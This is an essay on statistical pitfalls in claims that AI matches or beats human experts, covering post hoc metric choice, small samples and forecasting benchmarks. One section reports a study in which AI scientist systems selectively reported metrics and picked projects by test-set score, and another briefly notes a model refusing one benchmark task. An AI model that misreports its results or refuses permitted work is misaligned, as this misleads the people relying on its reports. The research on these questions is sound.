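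Readers can roughly correct a reported p-value for this selection. If a team picked the best of five independent measures, the chance that luck alone would produce at least one p-value of *p* or lower is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. A p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.14, which is weak evidence, while 0.001 becomes 0.005, which is still strong.

Correcting for the choice of measure requires knowing how many measures the team could have chosen. A team that picked one measure after seeing the results ran only one test, so it has no obvious number to divide the significance threshold by. Outsiders can count the measures in the paper, but not the ones the team would have used if the results had been different.

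Gelman and Loken prefer to analyse all the relevant comparisons together in a multilevel model, which estimates how much the true gaps vary and pulls extreme results towards the average. In 2012, Gelman co-wrote a paper called "Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons". Gelman (2014), in *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, admits that he now spends lots of time worrying about them. The two positions are compatible, since a model can adjust only for the comparisons researchers include. Gelman and Loken also warn that the results can depend heavily on the model's assumptions when there are few comparisons, and this concern applies to a set of five measures.

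### Testing the argument

When several measures are defensible, a team can decide which one to emphasise after seeing the results. If it would have emphasised another measure had the results been different, its headline is weaker evidence than the same p-value would be on a measure fixed in advance.

Sometimes only one measure is defensible. For reading comprehension, giving partial credit for nearly correct answers is better than requiring an exact match, whichever side wins. A team that switches to a plainly better measure after seeing the results helps readers, and it doesn't increase the risk of a false win if it would have switched whatever the results. One test is whether the team's reason for switching would persuade someone who hoped the other side would win.

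However, researchers can easily find good reasons for choosing a measure after they see the results. Gelman and Loken cite Humphreys, Sanchez and Windt, who describe how a researcher with several reasonable measures may infer, perhaps correctly, that the one with a significant result is the least noisy, and then mistakenly draw conclusions from that measure alone.

It is often hard to show that a team chose its measure after seeing the results. When the AI and the experts are equally good, five measures will disagree most of the time, as calculated above, so even disciplined teams will publish many tables in which different measures favour different sides. It is more suspicious when the main measure changes between versions of a paper, as it did for the pneumonia detector CheXNet, but the change doesn't show what the team had seen when it made it.

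The hardest premise to prove is that different results would have led to a different emphasis, because it concerns something that didn't happen. Gelman and Loken admit that it may seem unfair to criticise researchers for what they would have done, but they argue that anyone who uses a p-value has already accepted this kind of reasoning. They also point out that researchers who insist they would have done the same analysis regardless could have registered it in advance. A consistent record can also count in a team's favour, as it does for OpenAI, which has consistently counted ties as successes on GDPval.

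Some researchers might accept all three premises and still say that a paper should report what they found rather than what they expected to find. Gelman and Loken sympathise, though they point out that the p-value then loses its meaning. The finding may still be true, but it needs other support, such as new data.

### Whether the timing can matter

Philosophers have long debated a more general version of this question. A theory predicts a result if scientists proposed the theory before they knew the result, and accommodates it if they built the theory to fit it. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher 1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce and Popper among its supporters.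 *State of the field*, a review of the debate, considers a scientist whose misbehaviour seems to be pretending that she has more support for a theory than she does. That complaint makes sense only if accommodation gives less support than prediction.

The opposing view is that a table of results provides the same evidence whether the team chose its headline metric before or after seeing it. Likelihoodists measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another by the ratio of the data's probability under each. Bayesians combine that ratio with how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. Neither calculation depends on when the team chose the metric.

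I can't find fault with this when readers have the whole table, but a headline is not the whole table.

 

Suppose we compare an AI with experts on five independent measures. Either it is equal to them on all five, or it is better on all five by enough to have a 50% chance of a significant win on each. A reader learns only that the AI won significantly on accuracy, one of the five.

| What the reader knows | Probability if the AI is better | Probability if the sides are equal | Ratio |
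|---|---|---|---|
| The AI won on accuracy, the measure fixed in advance | 50% | 2.5% | 20 |
| The AI won on at least one of five, and the team reported a win | 97% | 12% | 8 |
| The AI won on accuracy and on none of the other four | 3.1% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

The same announcement favours the AI by a factor of 20 if the team fixed the measure in advance, but only by about 8 if it would have announced a win on any measure. When the reader sees all five results and four are not significant, the factor falls to 1.4, which is almost no evidence. That last figure is the same no matter when the team chose its headline. The objection therefore holds only when the team reports all its results.

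Giordano (2025), in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, gives the general form of this reply. Selective reporting changes the likelihood, because the reader sees a result only if it passed some filter. The correct likelihood divides the ordinary one by the probability of passing:

P(*x* | *θ*, reported) = P(*x* | *θ*) / P(passing the filter | *θ*)

Here *x* is the reported result and *θ* is the true value. In Giordano's extreme case, a dishonest assistant repeats an experiment until a measurement is very close to 20 and reports only that one. The reader would have received a number near 20 whatever the value of *θ*, so the two probabilities cancel and the report gives no information about *θ*.

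Bayesians who say it doesn't matter when researchers stop collecting data often cite a 1963 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Savage. Giordano points out that the paper's claim covers only stopping rules that are certain to be met eventually, and that it assumes nobody discards any data.

Simonsohn simulated a researcher who tested for an effect that did not exist and used four kinds of flexibility, including a choice among three measures. In 20.8% of cases, the results met a common Bayesian standard, which requires the data to be at least three times as probable with an effect as without one. The p-value fell below 0.01 in 20.1% of cases, so the Bayesian standard gave no extra protection.

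A Bayesian reader can take into account how plausible the claim was to begin with. If the reader thought beforehand that the AI was as likely as not to be better, a Bayes factor of 20 raises the probability to 95% and a factor of 8 raises it to 89%, so selective reporting does little harm. If the reader gave the claim a 1% chance, the same factors raise it to only 17% and 7%. A post hoc headline about a task where AI already does well elsewhere therefore deserves less suspicion than one about a surprising new ability.

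### Evidence from medicine

The clearest evidence that researchers change their measures comes from clinical trials. Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies that called for a correction letter in 58 of the 67 trials they checked. The trialists added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, and declared only about 14% of all the outcomes they added. Thirteen trials left out at least one planned primary outcome.

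Goldacre and colleagues recorded the discrepancies without judging motives, and their counts don't show how many of the changes helped the favoured treatment. In an earlier review that they cite, eight studies examined the effect of switching outcomes and found that it favoured significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see all the outcomes that the trialists had measured.

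Research on medical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of a disease or event, is closer to AI. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) examined 306,888 values of the area under the ROC curve (AUC) from the abstracts of medical papers. Many researchers call a model "good" or "excellent" when its AUC passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The values should form a smooth curve if nobody aimed for these thresholds, but there were too many just above each one and too few just below.

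Journals that prefer impressive results could produce a similar pattern, but White and colleagues also found it in *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers for novelty or impact. Repeated analysis and selective reporting are therefore likely causes. This is evidence that researchers adjust their analyses to improve their score on one measure, a practice related to switching measures but distinct from it.

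*Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) found no available protocol for any of the 62 cancer studies it examined. In 15, the results didn't match the analyses described in the methods section. Most of the 15 had added analyses, but one reported only two of its five planned algorithms, and another reported only the "most robust" of four models.

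In 32 of the studies, the researchers compared their own models with one another in the discussion, although none had named this as an aim. They used the AUC to support the comparison in 25 studies and also reported calibration, which is how well the predicted risks match what happens, in only four. A model that overstates every patient's risk by 10 percentage points has the same AUC as one that gets the risks right. But the AUC is also the customary measure in this field, so the researchers may have chosen it out of habit more than to get the best result.

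Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards*, found that 20 of the 21 abstracts that recommended a model for daily practice described models that nobody had tested on outside data. This shows that researchers in the field often claim too much, but not that they chose their measures after seeing the results.

### AI systems that choose their own measures

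Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether AI systems that carry out research report only the measure that makes them look good. They studied two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, run them and write the papers. They invented a task that the systems couldn't have seen in training, which was to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

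They also invented two equally reasonable measures. One gives more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to sequences with many different colours. By mislabelling some of the test data, the team could lower the score on whichever measure it chose. A system that reported selectively would then switch to the other measure.

Neither system consistently chose the measure that gave the better score. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which that measure gave the worse score. When the colour measure came first, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape measure, which gave the better score, in the other three. Those three runs look like selective reporting, but the order of the measures in the instructions mattered much more. The AI Scientist v2 reported both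 measures in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 runs it replaced both with something else, such as an F1 score. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but the choices were arbitrary.

The systems were less careful when choosing which experiment to write up. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate projects and reversed their scores on the test data, which researchers are supposed to keep for a final check, so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that project before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing the project with the best test score exaggerates performance in the same way as choosing the best of five measures.

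Luo and colleagues then gave another AI model a set of papers, half of which misused measures, and asked it to identify those papers. It was right 49% of the time with only the paper, no better than guessing, and 73.5% of the time when it also had the code and the logs of each step. They had planted many of the errors themselves, so real ones may be easier or harder to find. Still, the result supports the idea that a finished paper contains few traces of how its authors chose the measure.

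The experiment covered only two systems from 2025, with 10 runs per condition, and newer systems may behave differently. It was also about how AI systems report their own research, not how people report contests between AI and experts.

There is little direct evidence from comparisons of AI with human experts. The studies of trials and prediction models show that researchers in neighbouring fields change outcomes, favour round numbers and overstate their results, but they don't measure how often this happens when AI is compared with people. Individual cases such as CheXNet are suggestive at best. An audit like the one by Goldacre and colleagues would give a much better answer, but it would need dated plans to compare with the published papers, and Dhiman and colleagues found none in 62 studies.

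## Small samples and unstable winners

Luck can move scores further when a study has fewer cases, so false wins are easiest to find in small studies. Comparisons between AI and experts are often small because expert work is expensive. Two tests of research judgement from 2026 had opposite headline results. In August, researchers at Anthropic reported that models judged research proposals worse than people do, and in October another group reported that the best model designed experiments more efficiently than the best experts.

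### Two meanings of "taste"

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can tell which research proposals experienced people prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, four per proposal, first alone and then again after discussing disagreements in pairs. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other and felt strongly confident. The AI has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

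*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn, has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or expert proposes experiments and interprets the results, and the same AI coding agent runs the experiments for both. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one specialised processor. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the best attempt is the human baseline. The compute multiplier, which is the score, is the processor time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier, averaged over its runs and tasks, was 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

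The first test defines "taste" as agreeing with experts about which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has tried them, while the second defines it as making good use of experiments on a problem somebody else chose. A model could easily be better at one than the other. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55% on the first test, which is close to guessing, and had a multiplier of 0.84 on the second, roughly level with the best experts.

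Other tests also suggest that AI is weaker at choosing what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals with what researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The two headlines are therefore compatible, though each is less certain than it sounds.

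### What 60% of 92 pairs can show

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a success rate. It contains every true rate *p* that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate *p̂*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) and *n* is the number of cases. Solving for *p*, with *z* = 1.96, gives:

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

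Fable 5's result of 60% on 92 pairs has an interval from 49.8% to 69.4%. Guessing would have a true rate of 50%, which is barely inside that interval, so the result is just compatible with guessing.

Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. The 19 scores have a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points, compared with the 50% and 5.2 points expected from guessing. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which is some evidence that it did more than guess. But both scores come from the same 92 pairs, so the rise is not a separate confirmation.

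Seven of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored below 50%, and the lowest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 41%. A model that guesses would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests this size, so none of these scores shows that a model is worse than guessing.

To plan a study, researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of a significant result if the expected difference is real. For a true rate *p*₁ and a fixed comparison rate *p*₀, the number of pairs needed is approximately:

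*n* = [(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

| Difference to detect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 60% from guessing (50%) | 194 |
| 60% from a human score known to be exactly 77% | 53 |
| 60% from a human score of 77% that also has to be estimated | About 116 for each side |

The last row uses a similar formula that allows for luck on both sides. With 92 pairs, a model that is truly right 60% of the time has slightly less than an even chance of doing significantly better than guessing. The test is therefore too small to reliably tell a weak judge of proposals from a model that is guessing.

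### How the human score was estimated

Baig and colleagues calculated the 77% from researchers' scores of the proposals, not by having a group of people sit the test. They measured how often other researchers' scores favored the same proposal as the researcher who supplied the answer, using only researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the proposals answered different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. When none had, the team drew one person's score for each proposal and compared the two. Seven pairs produced only ties, so the estimate covers 85.

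The result also depends on which pairs the team kept. A few proposals appeared in so many pairs that the team limited each proposal to ten pairs and removed the excess by a fixed rule. When the team removed pairs at random instead, human agreement ranged from 70% to 82%, with a median of 77%, so the fixed rule did not favour people.

The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, counting judgements at any level of confidence. The team kept only confident judgements and large score gaps, and justified these filters by showing that they raised agreement in the same data. Some of that improvement may have been luck, in which case agreement on new pairs could be lower than 77%. On the other hand, Baig and colleagues think 77% is slightly too low, because comparing scores from two people adds noise when one of them marks more harshly.

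The tasks also differed slightly, because the researchers gave their own opinions while the team mainly asked the models to predict what a particular researcher had thought. This probably matters little for the best model, Fable 5, since it also scored 60% when the team asked for its own judgement.

If every pair counts as separate evidence, the human estimate has an interval from about 67% to 85%, and people's 17-point lead over Fable 5 has an interval from about 4 to 31 points. The lead would be significant, but its size would be very uncertain.

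### Tasks, experts and raters

The pairs contain only 50 different proposals, and four of these appear in ten pairs each. A model that misjudges one of the four can get many pairs wrong for the same reason, so the pairs are not really separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians call this clustering, and ignoring it usually makes intervals too narrow.

When Baig and colleagues removed the pairs that contained those four proposals, 52 pairs were left. The human score fell to about 70% and Fable 5's rose to 62%. Even a simple calculation puts the interval for this 8-point gap at about −10 to 26 points, so people had no significant lead on this more independent set. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 56% to 40%, which shows how much a few proposals had raised its score.

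If cases come in groups of *m* and any two in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average increases by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If the 92 pairs behaved like groups of four with a correlation of 0.3, the factor would be 1.9, and the pairs would carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. The interval around 60% would run from about 46% to 73%. These values are only an illustration, because pairs that share proposals don't fall into neat groups.

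A comparison with experts can have three sample sizes, and the smallest often limits what it can show.

| | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 92 pairs made from 50 proposals | 8 tasks |
| Human experts | 10 researchers | 24 experts, at least 2 per task |
| Raters who decide what is correct | 6 of the same 10 researchers | None, because a program scores the results |

In TASTE, one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers and another supplied 27. A model that shared those two people's preferences would do well, even if most safety researchers disagreed with them. Adding thousands of pairs from the same two people would narrow the confidence interval, but the result would be no more informative about researchers in general.

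TasteVal's smallest sample is its set of eight tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one, so its score covers seven. Jaffe and Sherburn report that multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. If one of the seven tasks had a multiplier of 20, removing it would lower an overall multiplier of 2.3 to 1.6.

*TasteVal* allows for this clustering with a two-level bootstrap. The bootstrap draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, repeating some and omitting others, and then redraws the AI's runs within each task. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. This is much better than treating every run as independent. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the choice of tasks caused most of the uncertainty.

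Even so, the interval is probably too narrow. As they describe it, the bootstrap redraws tasks and AI runs but leaves the best human attempt on each task unchanged, so it ignores the luck of which experts took part. The bootstrap also tends to understate uncertainty when there are very few tasks. If nearly all the uncertainty comes from the seven tasks, a standard correction widens the interval to roughly 0.9 to 5.7, which includes 1, the value for equal efficiency. In Opus 5.5's favour, the baseline it beat was the best expert on each task, not the average one.

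More runs per task would barely make the overall average more precise. If tasks differ as much as runs of the same task do, the variance of that average is proportional to 1/*T* + 1/(*TR*), where *T* is the number of tasks and *R* the number of runs per task. With eight tasks, going from six runs each to 60 reduces the standard error by only 7%, while doubling the number of tasks reduces it by 29%. Halving the standard error would take about 32 tasks. At an average of $9,123 per expert attempt, two attempts at each of the 24 extra tasks would cost about $440,000, which is probably why there are only eight tasks.

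Large datasets can have the same weakness. *IdeaTaste* covers more than 90,000 AI proposals but only four research areas, so a claim about research in general depends on a sample of four.

### Leaders that depend on a few tasks

How easily a ranking can change is also a problem when AI models compete only with one another. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined ten public benchmarks for a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. For each benchmark, Oh compared up to 20 leading models in pairs, called the one with the better average score the winner, and applied three tests:

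- The average lead should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
- The winner should be ahead on more than 60% of the tasks.
- It should take the removal of more than 20% of the tasks to reverse the result.

In more than half of the comparisons, the winner failed at least one test. This figure measures how fragile the rankings are, not the share of leaders that would lose their place if a task were dropped, which is probably smaller. A winner can fail the second test, for example, by being far ahead on a few tasks and slightly behind on most. It would then lead on average score but not on the number of tasks won.

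The third test is the most relevant to post hoc choice. It looks for the smallest set of tasks whose removal would reverse the result. Someone who wanted the other side to win would drop these tasks after seeing the scores. Removing tasks at random would reverse far fewer rankings. On a benchmark with eight tasks, a winner fails if there is any one task whose removal reverses the result.

Oh looked most closely at a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Failures were most common among the top ten models, where the differences are smallest and most claims to be best are made. Samples of seven subjects gave about the same failure rate as all 57. More tasks therefore don't always make the winner clearer, since two models may really be good at different things.

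Oh recommends that researchers match their wording to the evidence, which requires no new experiments. Oh also points to two leaderboards that already report uncertainty. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences, reports confidence intervals with its ratings. FEV-Bench, a forecasting benchmark, reports bootstrap intervals for its win rates, and these show that many of the gaps between top models could be due to chance.

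### Why significant results exaggerate

A small study can find a significant effect only if its estimate is large, whether or not the true effect is, so a significant result from a small study is not especially impressive. With 92 pairs, a score has to differ from 50% by about 10 points to be significant. If the true difference is 5 points, every significant result will be at least twice the true difference.

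The next table shows what happens on 92 independent pairs, using a bell curve for luck.

| True lead over guessing | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant differences | Share of them in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | 12 points | 29% |
| 5 points | 16% | 13 points | 1% |
| 10 points | 48% | 14 points | Almost none |
| 20 points | 97% | 20 points | Almost none |

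When the true lead is tiny, results depend mostly on chance, and more than a quarter of the significant ones point the wrong way. In those cases, a model slightly better than guessing would appear significantly worse. Statisticians call an exaggerated estimate a type M error, for magnitude, and an estimate in the wrong direction a type S error, for sign. Both errors become rare when the true difference is large compared with the standard error.

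On TasteVal, a model with an interval as wide as Opus 5.5's would need a measured multiplier of about 2 to be significantly better than the experts. If its true multiplier were 1.3, any significant win would overstate it by at least half. Opus 5.5 also had the highest multiplier of 20 models, at 2.3. Some of its lead over the others is probably luck, and a repeat with new tasks would be more likely to give it a lower multiplier than a higher one.

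Selection causes the exaggeration, so it disappears if readers average all the results, significant or not. Jaffe and Sherburn make this possible by publishing every model's score. They are more confident in the trend across models than in any single multiplier. But the trend also depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of computing time, have doubled only about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration.

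### No significant difference is not equality

A non-significant result doesn't show that two sides are equally good, though people often read it that way. In another experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from two models on four tasks, to imitate research in which nobody supplies a clear measure of success. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell to 49% of its usual value (interval 19% to 104%) and that of Opus 4.5 to 40% (13% to 110%). Neither drop was significant, because both intervals include 100%, which means no change. It would still be a serious mistake to conclude that hiding the rule makes no difference. The best estimate is that it roughly halves a model's efficiency, and Jaffe and Sherburn report it that way.

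They are less careful about the division of work between the model that designs experiments and the agent that runs them. To test whether this division held models back, they had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 1.05 times as high with the division as without it, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, and they call the two setups "statistically indistinguishable". That is accurate, but the division could still have cut the model's efficiency by almost a third or raised it by two thirds.

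An equivalence test can provide evidence that two sides are about equal. Before seeing any results, researchers set a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. They then run two tests. The first checks whether they can rule out that one side is worse by more than the margin, and the second whether they can rule out that it is better by more than the margin. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval for the difference that lies inside the margin. The dental study used only the first test to claim that an AI was "non-inferior" to its readers.

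Drug regulators commonly require the ratio between a generic drug and the original to be between 0.8 and 1.25. The 90% interval for the two TasteVal setups is about 0.7 to 1.5, so they would fail. They would pass with a margin from 0.65 to 1.55, so researchers have to set the margin in advance. If they choose it after seeing the interval, they can make almost any two things count as equal.

Showing that an AI and human experts perform equally well usually takes more data than showing that one beats the other. Suppose an AI and human researchers both truly agreed with the TASTE answers 77% of the time, and the team wanted to show that the two were within 5 percentage points of each other. To have an 80% chance of success, the team would need about 1,200 independent pairs for each side, or 13 times as many as TASTE has.

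## AI forecasters against the best human forecasters, 2024 to 2026

Forecasting is in one way a cleaner test than judging research proposals, because forecasts are checked against events rather than opinions. Yet since 2024, people have used forecasting results to claim variously that AI is better than the best humans, equal to them, or well behind them.

Most of the comparisons use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

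### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) announced a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested it on 177 questions from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into a crowd forecast. They called it superhuman because it did about as well as the crowd, and crowds do better than most individuals. Their announcement gave only the accuracy figures below, and the Brier scores appear in *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus.

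| Measure | AI | Crowd | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 87.0% | AI |
| Brier score | 0.0999 | 0.0952 | Crowd |
| Brier score after recalibrating the AI only | 0.0934 | 0.0952 | AI |

The AI's lead in accuracy is smaller than the 1.4-point margin of error that Phan and colleagues gave for its score. Accuracy is also a poor measure of probability forecasts, and the announcement doesn't define it. If it is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. A commenter in *AI forecasting bots incoming*, an online discussion of the bot, guessed that accuracy meant the average probability given to the actual outcome.

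That second version rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and announces *p*. The expected accuracy is *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). If *q* is 60%, this equals 0.4 + 0.2*p*, so the forecaster does best by announcing 100%. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a measure that rewards honesty in this way a proper scoring rule.

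The recalibration in the last row, known as Platt scaling, adjusts all of a forecaster's probabilities with one formula fitted to questions whose answers are known:

ln(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = *a* + *b* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5, for example, a forecast of 70% becomes 78% and one of 90% becomes 96%. This adjustment is a legitimate way to improve a forecaster, but it could improve a crowd too. The AI's score fell by 0.0065, and the crowd would have regained the lead if its own score had fallen by just over 0.0018.

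FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* asked whether the bot would still win if the crowd's forecasts were recalibrated too. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting, and it disclosed that a simple bot with superhuman skill would make much of its work obsolete. It also had to withdraw a claim that Phan and colleagues had used a weaker human baseline than the Metaculus crowd. Whatever FutureSearch's motives, the table supports its objection about recalibration. The winner depends on the measure, but the announcement doesn't show whether Phan and colleagues chose accuracy before or after they had the Brier scores.

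All three rows come from backtesting, or asking an AI about past events while trying to hide the outcomes from it. Leakage occurs when information about the outcomes gets through. Phan and colleagues restricted the bot to articles dated before a cutoff. A critic in *AI forecasting bots incoming* searched for "Israel attack on Iran", the subject of one of the announcement's examples, with a cutoff in October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. Unedited articles can leak too, because those that turned out to be right may attract more readers and rank higher in searches. The model may also remember the answer. Phan and colleagues believed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, but the model knew who had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month, the subject of a Metaculus question. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating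 Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that leakage takes many forms and makes such results hard to trust.

Danny Halawi, who had built a competing system, ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. The bot was about as far behind the crowd as it was ahead of someone who always answers 50%. As another participant in the discussion pointed out, someone else also needed to check Halawi's result, but the gap he found is much larger than any in the table.

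FutureSearch criticised three other papers from the same year. Schoenegger and colleagues reported that a group of AI models was statistically no different from a human crowd. Their study used 31 questions and counted forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The crowd scored 0.19, so always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, would also have counted as equivalent. Halawi and colleagues wrote that their system, which scored 0.179, "nears" the crowd, which scored 0.149, although they elsewhere treated a difference of more than 0.02 as large. Hsieh and colleagues compared human forecasts with AI forecasts made later, when more information was available.

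In 2024, FutureSearch thought that AI could be better than experienced forecasters but that it was very unlikely to be close to the crowd or the top 2% on Metaculus. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models' Brier scores "ostensibly" beat the crowd's, but the models did significantly worse than a group of experts.

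The best-supported backtest came from a laboratory at Bridgewater, an investment firm. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents search the news, a supervisor agent reconciles their forecasts, and a statistical step corrects the result. On past questions, the system scored 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The team found leakage in 1.65% of search results, and even a small amount could matter when the lead is only 0.003. In a live test on 64 markets, the system scored close to the market consensus, and the team acknowledged that 64 markets were too few to tell the two apart.

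### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids leakage by asking about future events. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the overall score weights the two halves equally.

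The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. In October 2025 they still led the best AI model by 0.081 to 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Some months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017, equal to about a year of AI progress. It projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

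In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The closest, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, while systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. If chance variation follows a bell curve, these values put Cassi AI's system about a quarter of a standard error behind the superforecasters and the others about one standard error behind. These results don't establish parity, which would need an equivalence test.

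Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time an AI had done so, and 17 submissions ranked above them on dataset questions. In the same article, the institute cautioned that it had last collected human forecasts in 2024, that its statistical method for linking them to newer questions was becoming less reliable, and that the overlapping intervals were more consistent with parity than with an AI victory.

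### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and owns the trademark on the word, so it has a commercial reason to resist the claim. It is also developing its own AI forecasting tools. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* first objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with people who had stopped competing two years earlier. Those people had also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs in teams.

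The objection is sound, because people may forecast better now than in 2024, if only by using AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made people 24–28% more accurate. The baseline may therefore understate what a team of superforecasters could do now, but nobody has measured by how much.

Good Judgment's second objection, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), is that AI has an advantage on dataset questions, which reward looking up long data series and calculating how often something usually happens. Developers also now know where these questions come from, which the superforecasters in 2024 did not. Market questions require more judgement about unusual events, but some resemble dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Clients pay Good Judgment for forecasts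 about politics and new risks, where data are scarce, and ForecastBench may reveal little about whether AI or human forecasters are better at those.

The third objection is that an AI can look good on market questions by copying the market price. The benchmark supplies a price from ten days before the forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the price it was shown. But the superforecasters also saw a price, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. The comparison should therefore be between what each side added to the price.

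### What 527 forecasters added to the price

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, answered this with 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. ForecastBench already subtracts the market's own squared error on the day the forecasts were due from each forecaster's, which gives an adjusted score that is negative for anyone who beats the market. It then converts the result to the Brier Index, which the institute introduced in March 2026:

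Brier Index = (1 − √(adjusted score + *C*)) × 100

Here *C* is the market's average squared error over all the questions. On this scale, 100 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 50.

| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
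| Someone who submits the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

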